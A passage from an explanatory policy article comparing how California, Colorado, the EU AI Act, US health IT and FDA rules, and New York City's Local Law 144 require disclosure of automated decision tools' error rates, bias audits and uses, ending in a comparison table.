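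The first part of this test comes close to regulating overtrust. A recruiter who thinks "90% accurate" means that 90 of every 100 flags are right doesn't know how to interpret the output. On a strict reading, a business would have good reason to teach its staff the tool's positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, because otherwise the law would treat the tool as fully automated. On a looser reading, staff might only need to know that a high score is bad.

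If the recruiter meets California's standard, the tool falls outside the state's regulations, and applicants lose their rights under them. Colorado's August draft gives the example of an employer that uses a tool to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. Suppose a recruiter who meets California's standard makes the final choice after reading the scores and the applications. California's regulations would not require the employer to give the 77 rejected applicants an explanation, whereas Colorado would probably require one for most of them, unless the employer could show that the scores played only a minor part.

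California's approach assumes that involving a competent person makes a decision safe enough. But the NHS readers in Taib and colleagues' study would presumably have counted as competent, and the mammogram tool still seems to have misled them.

Where no qualified person is involved in the decision, California requires more than Colorado. A business must give notice by the time it collects the data, and explain which data affect the output, how it will use the output and what happens to people who opt out. People can later ask how the tool processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must also let them opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

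Zweifel-Keegan does not list error rates among these disclosures. Under one exception, an employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or appeal if it uses a tool solely to assess applicants' ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This exception might still encourage testing, because an employer that relied on it would need some evidence that the tool worked.

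### American rules on medical software

A US federal health IT rule published in 2024 came closer to showing operators error rates. It requires companies that sell certified patient-record software to give users access to "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply with the software. These include each tool's intended use, uses to avoid, training data, measures of validity and fairness, and who tested it on outside data. A nurse could look them up in the record software without searching for a model card.

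The rule doesn't specify positive predictive value as the measure of validity, and it lets a company state that results from outside data aren't available. It also doesn't require the health-record company to find out the error rates of tools that a hospital bought elsewhere. In December 2025 the federal health department proposed removing the source attributes as part of a deregulation programme. A hospital that wants these figures would be wise to require them in its contracts.

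The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled medical devices recommends that labelling describe how the model performed, how its developer tested it and what its known limitations are. It includes a sample model card. The guidance is not binding, however, and covers only software that the FDA regulates as a device. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from this category if a professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely primarily on them. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion to make it more permissive. Like California's test, the exclusion depends partly on a professional's ability to check the recommendations, but a professional who is able to check them may not do so.

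### New York City's missing audits

New York City has enforced a disclosure law for hiring tools, Local Law 144, since July 2023. An employer may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races:

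impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group

Laux and Ruschemeier use the same calculation in a European hiring example. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. This is below the minimum of 0.80 that the hypothetical developer promised, but one more interview for a woman would raise it to 1, so an overseer might reasonably decide the process was fair. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chose good candidates. An employer who picked from a large pool by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1.

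Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices (3%). The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that thinks its recruiters make the real decisions can publish nothing, and an outsider can't distinguish it from an employer that uses no tool.

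In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The city had received only two complaints about such tools in about two years, which is unsurprising because applicants who never receive a notice have little reason to complain.

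### How the rules compare with the sample label

The table compares each regime's requirements with the sample label for the screening tool and shows what the person subject to the decision learns. It describes the health IT rule as published in 2024.

| Regime | Intended use and uses to avoid | Error rates | Results by group | Who tested the tool | What the decision subject learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
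| EU AI Act (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, for the deployer | Accuracy, by a measure the developer chooses | Where appropriate | Not required | For Annex III uses, that the deployer used AI and, on request, its role in the decision |
| Colorado (from January 2027) | Yes, for the deployer | Not listed in the act | Not listed | Not listed | That the deployer uses a tool and, after an adverse outcome, the tool's role and how to request a review |
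| California (from January 2027) | Purpose only, for the decision subject | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | How the tool works and, on request, the person's own output |
| US health IT rule | Yes, for users of the record software | Measures of validity, but not necessarily positive predictive value | Measures of fairness | Yes, if anyone tested it on outside data | Nothing |
| FDA draft labelling guidance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | The FDA reviews the developer's evidence | Nothing, unless the patient uses the device |
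| New York City Local Law 144 | Not required | Not required | Selection rates by sex and race, but not errors | An independent auditor | That the employer will use a tool, and a public summary of the audit |
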